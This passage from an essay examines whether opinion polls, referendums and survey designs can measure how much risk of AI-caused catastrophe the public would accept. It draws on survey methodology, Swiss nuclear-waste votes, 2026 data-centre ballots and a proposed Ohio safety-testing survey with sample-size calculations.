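|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | No | None | No | News coverage | No |
| Reuters/Ipsos | No | None | No | News coverage | No |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | No | Slower development, by an unstated amount | No | News coverage | No |
| AP-NORC | No | None | US government, in a question on priorities | News coverage | No |
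| AI Policy Institute | Dangers named, without a probability | Objections in words, without an amount | Congress, in one question | News coverage and campaigning | Only the alternatives vary |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | No | Less priority for innovation | Governments or firms, at random | Academic publication | No quantities |
| Australian risk survey | 0.5%, 1% and 5% | A delay of 10 or 50 years, for everyone | No | Publication and campaigning | Length of delay only |

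Only the Australian researchers stated a probability. None of the published accounts mentions an official who had agreed to consider the answers, or anything that respondents would actually have to give up. Under Carson and Groves's theory, people in these surveys had at most a weak reason to answer truthfully, and they lost nothing by answering carelessly.

Survey questions understandably leave out risk levels, because people disagree widely about the danger. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico asked about a pause without giving a probability, which let everyone use their own estimate but made it impossible to separate the risk people expect from the risk they would accept.

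In the same poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted to pause AI. So at least 15% saw that risk and did not choose a pause, which suggests that some people tolerate a good deal of danger. However, some of them answered "don't know", and others may have thought a pause would not work.

### Whether anyone expected the answers to count

A poll can influence policy even if no government has promised to act on it. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* argued that a 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute could embolden policymakers. In that survey, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Candidates in the November 2026 midterms have an obvious reason to read such polls, so a respondent may be right to think her answer has some effect, though a tiny one.

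Many respondents probably don't think their answers will affect AI policy. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that in May 2026, two-thirds of Americans said government policy would probably not or certainly not make sure AI is used appropriately. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried about robots that kill everybody and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

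Doubting the government is different from thinking that a survey has no influence. A respondent who would prefer standards under a competent government could sensibly choose a ban if they expect officials to write bad rules.

People who expect their answers to have influence may have a reason to misstate their views. If a woman wants AI companies to slow down but expects politicians to do about half of what the public demands, her best answer to Quinnipiac's question is "stop". If she expects politicians to overreact to a frightening headline, her best answer is to keep the current pace. A question with four options can't remove these incentives.

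Most pollsters would say they were not trying to measure the most risk people would accept. The AP-NORC poll asked which goals the government should treat as important. About 80% of respondents said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and around half said the same about promoting innovation. A senator deciding what to work on can use that comparison without knowing whether voters would accept a 1% risk of extinction.

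Polls are also useful for tracking change if pollsters keep the wording the same. The share of Australians who told the Lowy Institute that AI's risks outweigh its benefits was 64%, up 12 points from 2024. The wording might affect the exact level, but it cannot explain the rise. Smaller changes deserve more caution. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the margin of error was 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

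### From worry to a signature

Saying that AI is a threat takes little effort, so researchers have also studied whether people are willing to act on that view. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, sought $52,750 to test which messages about AI risk lead people to act. In a trial published in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act.

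Environmental harm scored highest on the trial's index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest. These are index scores, not percentages of people willing to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), an earlier test of messages on 1,063 people, also found that existential risk was the least effective theme.

These results seem to clash with the Quinnipiac poll, in which 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The concern may be shallow, and people may report it mainly because a pollster raised it. Or people may be sincerely worried but see nothing useful to do, since a resident can help stop a data centre by attending a council meeting, but no single person can do much about extinction.

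The trial cannot show which explanation is right, and neither explanation would mean that people accept the risk. Theusch could vote against accepting a 1% chance of extinction in a referendum and still never go to a protest, because voting takes an hour and has a clear result, while campaigning takes months and may achieve nothing.

Over a quarter of the participants in the trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, far below the 86% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they support independent safety standards. The gap does not measure hypothetical bias, because the two groups live in different countries and answered different questions, and someone who favours regulation may dislike petitions or want to keep their name private. A signature shows that a person cares enough about regulation to spend a minute asking for it, but signing does not require them to choose between AI's benefits,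 such as faster growth or an earlier cure, and its dangers.

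## How far the fixes reach for a catastrophe that has never happened

The surveys that came closest to real votes had several advantages, each of which would be hard to reproduce in a survey about AI risk. In Middleborough, the town could carry out the policy, residents knew they would have to pay for it, and a ballot later showed how they voted.

### An authority that can deliver

In the example question, a government decides whether the programme goes ahead. In practice, companies build AI systems, and companies in more than one country can do so. A voter who knows this may doubt that voting no would keep her safe.

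The neighbour from the earlier calculation values the extra income at $60,000 and the harm from a 1% risk of death at $100,000, so she would refuse the bargain as described. But she may think that if her country refuses, there is a 70% chance that another country will build the same system, leaving her with the same danger and none of the income. Refusing then leaves her with a 0.7% risk. Accepting adds only 0.3 percentage points, a harm she values at $30,000, so she should say yes.

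gain from accepting = value of income − (1 − p) × harm from a 1% risk

Here p is the chance that someone else imposes the risk whatever the respondent's country does. She switches her answer from no to yes once p passes 40%. The survey would then count her as finding a 1% risk acceptable, although she would reject it if her country could prevent it.

If researchers tell people to assume that a "no" would stop the programme everywhere, those who can't imagine an authority with that power will answer about the world they know, where none exists. It is safer to ask about a smaller policy that a real government could carry out, such as compulsory safety tests within one American state, though a small policy may hardly change the risk of extinction.

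### A cost that people expect to bear

People know what it is like to receive a tax bill, but if no catastrophe happens, someone who accepted a 1% chance of extinction will have lived through the same events as someone who accepted none. Older people would also bear less of the risk themselves. If the danger is spread evenly over twenty years, a man who expects to live for five more bears only about a quarter of it.

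A cost in money is easier to believe. Johnston and colleagues recommend a payment that is realistic, familiar and compulsory. They point out problems with the obvious candidates, because only some people pay income tax and people can reduce their sales tax by buying less.

Economic models give a rough idea of how large the cost could be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of his scenarios the United States could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if it ignored future generations. He estimates that the country gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. One per cent of GDP is a little under $1,000 per person, so a survey could reasonably test costs up to about that amount.

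Charging people money turns the example question into one about willingness to pay. Johnston and colleagues say that the decision being studied should normally determine whether to ask about willingness to pay or willingness to accept. They add that questions about willingness to accept lead to more scenario rejection, and that it is harder to give people a reason to answer such questions truthfully.

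### When people replace the stated probability

Telling survey respondents that the risk is 1% doesn't make them believe it. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the median answer for the whole population would be 15%, the average 26% and the most common about 1%, and that 13% of people would say exactly zero. These figures are now more than three years old, but they show how much people's beliefs can differ before a survey gives them a number.

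A woman might believe the risk is 15% and be willing to accept up to 5% in return for the extra income. If she reads that the programme carries a 1% risk but still believes it is 15%, she will say no. The survey will then record that she refused a 1% risk, which she would have accepted.

She might also give the survey's figure some weight and act on a mixture of the two:

risk she acts on = w × stated risk + (1 − w) × her own estimate

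In this formula, w ranges from 0 (she ignores the survey) to 1 (she accepts its figure completely). The table shows the result for three versions of the question.

| Weight on the survey's figure | Told 0.1% | Told 1% | Told 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 8% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |

At a stated risk of 1%, she says yes only if w is above about 0.71. If she gives the two figures equal weight, she says no to all three versions and appears to fail the scope test. She has a definite limit but is applying it to a risk that the researcher did not intend, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that she ignores numbers or that she rejects every gamble with humanity's existence.

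The same thing could mislead a researcher about a whole country. Suppose every American would accept a 10% risk, but everyone answered using their own estimate of the risk instead of the stated 1%. At least half would reject the programme, because half put the danger at around 15% or more. The survey would then seem to show that at least half of Americans refuse a 1% risk, although all of them would accept it. People who believe the risk is zero create the opposite error, because they may say yes even if they would refuse a 1% risk.

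Rethink Priorities asked about AI in general, so a respondent could consistently believe in a 15% risk overall and a 1% risk from one programme. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote the report, also warn that people may not understand what different probabilities imply and that the format could strongly affect their answers. Their previous survey offered worded options, and an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". So some of those who named 15% may not have had that figure in mind before the survey asked for one.

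Better explanations can solve part of the problem. Johnston and colleagues mention short tutorials on risk, and grids or ladders that show probabilities visually. A grid with one black square among a hundred makes 1% easy to picture. But a patient can believe a surgeon's figure of 1% because hospitals have counted the deaths, and a picture can't provide such evidence about extinction.

Researchers can also measure what risk people assume instead of the stated figure. *Scenario adjustment in stated preference research* examines respondents who assume that an option would differ from its description in their own case, and demonstrates a correction using a survey about health-risk programmes. In an AI survey, the simplest version would be to ask people after the vote what risk they had in mind and use that number to analyze their votes. But someone who voted no because she distrusts technology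 companies might name a high risk to justify her vote.

Varying the stated risk at random gives some protection against this. Suppose that raising it from 1% to 10% raises the average believed risk from 12% to 15% and lowers support from 45% to 39%. Each extra percentage point of believed risk would then lower support by two points. The estimate would apply only to people who changed their belief, and it would be wrong if the larger number also lowered support in some other way, for example by making the programme's sponsors look reckless.

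Another option is to drop the stated probability and ask people to judge the programme at the risk they expect. If someone who expects a 15% risk said yes, that would put her limit at 15% or higher, and if she said no, it would be lower. She would not have to believe anything new, but the researcher would no longer control the risk, and people who expect a high risk may also differ from everyone else in many ways.

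### A village that voted on nuclear waste

No electorate has voted on a stated chance of extinction. Swiss votes on a nuclear waste repository may be the closest real case, because residents had to decide whether to accept a feared technology in return for money, and economists had surveyed them beforehand.

The proposed site was at Wellenberg, near the village of Wolfenschiessen in the canton of Nidwalden. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked villagers whether they would accept a repository for low- and medium-level waste. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog summary of the results, reports that 50.8% of 305 residents said yes when nobody offered them money. When the question offered compensation, only 24.6% did, and the amount made no difference. In a second survey, of 206 residents, the offer lowered acceptance from 41.0% to 27.4%.

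Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain this as motivation crowding-out: a payment weakens people's sense of civic duty. The idea goes back to Richard Titmuss, who claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors would make people less willing to give. The surveys suggest that the promise of income in the example question could lower support for the AI programme, even among people who want the money.

The villagers then received a real offer. Berclaz, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a chronicle of Swiss politics, describe a 1994 agreement that would have paid the village 3.5 million francs a year for forty years. The canton's electricity company would have received free power worth about the same amount. Wolfenschiessen voted in favour. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, a paper from the national waste cooperative, reports that 63% of voters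 agreed to host the company that would build and run the repository, and 70% approved the necessary zoning change.

The survey with compensation had found about 25% support, 38 points below the vote on hosting the company. The survey without compensation was only 12 points below the vote. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the survey compensation was for individuals, whereas the agreement paid the village, and residents had time to hear the arguments before they voted. Still, both surveys understated acceptance, as did the survey of goose hunters, who demanded more than they accepted in practice. A survey that promises people income from AI could make them look more cautious than they would be in a referendum.

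Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about a repository at Yucca Mountain and also found that annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition. Acceptance depended on how serious people thought the risk was for future generations and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. The survey had no matching ballot, so it cannot show whether real payments would have worked better than hypothetical ones.

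The Swiss village could not decide alone, because the repository also needed permits from the canton. In June 1995 the canton's voters rejected those permits, with 52.5% against. On the same day, 51.9% said no to an advisory question about their government's support for the project. The two results are almost identical, as Carson and Groves's theory would predict for two similar proposals. But the same people answered both questions in the same booth, and many probably just gave the same answer twice.

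Fewer people would have opposed the project in 1995 if exploratory drilling and the repository had been separate proposals, according to a study of that vote. The developers therefore returned in 2002 with a plan for a test tunnel only, but opposition rose to 57.5%. Voters in the host village again favoured the project, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. By 2011 the cantonal authorities had turned against the repository, and 79.7% of Nidwalden's voters opposed it in an advisory vote that year.

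So even a real vote does not give a survey one correct figure to match. A survey that predicted the 1995 result would have been off by 27 points by 2011. The result also depended on who could vote, since the village stood to gain the most money, while the rest of the canton would have lived near the waste for less money. If one country voted on the AI programme in the example, people in all other countries would share the danger without a vote.

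### Votes on data centres

Americans cast binding votes on data centres, AI's physical infrastructure, on 3 November 2026. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that 44 of the 47 places with local measures across the country had voted against data centres, one had voted in favour and two were still counting. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) puts the overall vote against data centres at 77%.

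Polls had predicted a very similar result. *US midterms* (Thornton and Ford, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac survey in which 72% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. An August Heatmap poll found 75%, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The activist group Data Center Resistance says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If so, the opposition also held up against a one-sided campaign.

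The match is less impressive than it looks, because the polls covered the whole country and the ballots covered only places where data centres were already a public issue. More than half of the measures were citizens' initiatives, so opponents were probably more numerous there than elsewhere. The measures also varied from outright bans on data centres to zoning changes for particular sites, which Wilmington, Ohio, voted on, according to WOWO. Earlier in the year, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved by 66% to 34% a rule requiring the city to hold a vote before creating large tax districts (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, 2026).

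These votes are very weak evidence of how people view catastrophe risk. Campaigners and voters talked mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, nearly 77% of voters approved a ban on data centres within the city, but Angela Huffman, a local organizer, said she did not oppose AI in general. A local ban also leaves the world's risk from AI much the same, because the company can build the data centre elsewhere.

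The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a data centre was already under construction. About three-quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow such developments. The mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against the measure, and a councillor warned that the developer might respond by separating its site from the town, which would lose the tax revenue. Residents who disliked the data centre but expected it to be built anyway could therefore have good reason to vote against the measure. A survey asking only whether they wanted a data centre would probably have predicted the wrong result.

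### The best survey a researcher could run now

Johnston and colleagues make recommendations for surveys meant to inform real decisions. Under these recommendations, respondents to a survey about AI would ideally cast a single yes or no vote on one policy at one compulsory cost. The decision rule must also be realistic. The United States does not hold national referendums, so a survey about a state law would be more believable than one about a federal law.

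Ohio would be a reasonable choice. Eighteen of its communities voted on data centres in November, and campaigners want a statewide measure on the 2027 ballot. Provided that a suitable bill exists, the question could read:

> A bill before the Ohio General Assembly would require independent safety tests before a company could run its most powerful new AI systems in Ohio. Inspectors would test [all / one in ten] of these systems. Every household would pay a fixed charge of $____ a year for ten years. If the bill fails, the current rules will stay in force. Would you vote for or against it?

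The survey would set the charge at random, between perhaps $20 and $1,000, to show how support falls as the cost rises. As a scope test, it would also choose at random between "all" and "one in ten". People who value the proposed tests should support "all" more often at the same charge. Neither version would mislead respondents, because the legislature could enact either one.

The question leaves out the probability of extinction because no researcher can truthfully say how much the tests would reduce it. Respondents therefore have no number to reject, but they have to judge the danger for themselves.

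Adding the charge to electricity bills would be convenient, because nearly everyone pays one. But many Ohioans already blame data centres for higher bills, so they might vote against the charge out of anger about electricity prices. A separate household charge avoids this, as long as people believe the state could collect it.

A randomly chosen half of the sample would also read a consequentiality script:

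> The committee responsible for this bill has asked for the results of this survey and will discuss them before it votes. If the bill becomes law, the state will collect the charge from every household, including yours.

The script covers both policy and payment consequentiality, and the researcher could use it only after a committee had agreed to these terms. The other half of the respondents would read who was running the survey but nothing about its influence. The researcher should not tell them that their answers won't count, because Johnston and colleagues advise against anything that explicitly reduces consequentiality.

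After the vote, the survey would ask people how likely they think it is that the committee will consider the results, that the state will make them pay, and that inspectors will carry out the tests. It would also ask how likely they think an AI catastrophe is with and without the law. Asking these questions before the vote might influence it, but asking them afterwards lets people give answers that justify how they voted. Johnston and colleagues caution that respondents may not answer such questions truthfully either.

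They recommend at least four to six focus groups before a survey, and more for unfamiliar subjects, followed by a small pilot. In the focus groups, the researcher could find out whether Ohioans think companies would move their systems to Indiana. If most do, the policy needs changing before the survey begins. For the main survey, mailing invitations to a random sample of addresses would be better than using an online panel of volunteers, who may differ from other people in ways the researcher can't observe.

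The researcher could also choose a policy that is likely to reach the ballot and survey people before the campaign, as Vossler and Watson did in Middleborough. The Ohio campaigners' proposal to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts is a good candidate. The researcher could then check the survey against a real vote, though that vote would be mainly about electricity and land. A bill on safety tests is closer to the question of catastrophe but much less likely to go to a referendum.

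### How many people to ask

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a difference of ten percentage points between people who read the consequentiality script and people who did not. The standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With support of 50% in one group and 60% in the other, n is 384, and a slightly more exact calculation gives 388, so about 390 people per group would be enough. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,560 people per group.

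The scope test divides the sample again, which makes four groups. With 390 people in each, or 1,560 in total, the survey could detect differences of about seven points for the script or the number of tests taken separately. It could not reliably show whether the script makes people pay more attention to the number of tests. Detecting a ten-point change in the effect of the number of tests would take about 3,140 people.

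The study would need many more respondents if few people believed the script. If the script convinced only 30% of readers that their answers count, and support among them changed by ten percentage points, support in the whole group would change by only three. The researcher would then need roughly 4,360 people in each half of the sample. Persuading a committee to make a firmer promise would probably cost less than recruiting the extra respondents.

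### Donations, petitions and small binding votes

Researchers can't put anyone at risk of extinction, but they can attach real consequences to smaller choices about AI. One method gives each participant $20 to keep or donate to an organization that works on AI safety. Because the donation is voluntary, participants face the temptation to leave the giving to others, as with the forest fund. Johnston and colleagues note that this temptation is weaker when a project goes ahead only if it raises enough money and donors get refunds if it doesn't.

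In another version, participants divide the $20 between a safety organization and one that uses AI to develop medicines, and keep nothing themselves. This removes the temptation to be selfish. But someone who would accept a 5% risk might still give all $20 to the safety organization because she thinks drug developers already have plenty of money. Her choice shows where she thinks another $20 would do the most good, which has little to do with how much risk she would accept.

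Petitions count only supporters, because opponents have nothing to sign. In Harwood, campaigners collected 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the 40 they needed to put their measure on the ballot. The signatures were evidence of strong feeling in part of the town, but gave no indication that the measure would lose by about three to one.

The most useful small experiment would copy the votes in Atlanta. Some groups would vote on whether everyone present should give $10 to fund independent tests of AI systems, and the majority's decision would bind everyone. Other groups would vote on the same question with no money involved. With 390 people voting under each condition, the donations would total at most $3,900.

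This experiment would show whether people exaggerate their support for AI safety when it costs them nothing, and by roughly how much. The bias might not be the same for a $500 annual charge or a gamble with extinction, since no single correction factor fit even the four causes in Atlanta. But the experiment would at least replace a guess about the direction of the bias with evidence from a related subject.

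### Whether a policy vote could reveal an acceptable risk

Suppose the Ohio survey works perfectly. The committee reads the results, every respondent believes they will pay, and a later referendum produces the same percentages. A critic could still argue that nobody has learned what chance of extinction Ohioans would accept.

A vote on a safety law shows what people would pay for safety, but not the highest risk they would accept, because that also depends on what they would gain from AI, which isn't part of the question. Suppose a man values the extra income from AI at $150,000 and his neighbour values it at $60,000, and both value the harm from a 1% risk of catastrophe at $100,000. If harm rises in proportion to the risk, he would accept a risk of up to 1.5% and she would accept up to 0.6%. Yet each would pay up to $10,000 for a law that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points without slowing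 AI down, so they would vote the same way at every price.

People can also cast the same vote for almost opposite reasons. One woman might vote for a $200 charge because she thinks the law would prevent a tiny risk that she considers intolerable, while another might think it would remove a large risk that she believes only slightly outweighs AI's benefits. Others may have no particular level of risk at which they would switch their vote, because they think nobody should make this choice for people in other countries or people not yet born.

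A defender of surveys can reply that legislators rarely need to know the highest risk people would accept. They have to decide whether to pass a particular law at a given cost, and the survey vote addresses that decision directly. Governments can use the value of a statistical life to decide which safety measures are worth their cost, even though economists don't ask roofers to name the highest risk of death they would accept.

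Researchers could also ask people to vote on a law that would give up some of AI's benefits to reduce its risk. The law might delay new systems by five years, and researchers would then ask how much risk people thought the delay would remove. Someone who believes it would cut the chance of extinction from 6% to 4%, and still votes no, apparently values getting the new systems five years sooner more than a two-percentage-point reduction in that risk. Votes on longer and shorter delays would give a more precise estimate of how much risk people would accept for those benefits. But this method relies on probabilities that people report with no penalty for being wrong, and they can't check them against past deaths, as a roofer can when judging the risk of the job.
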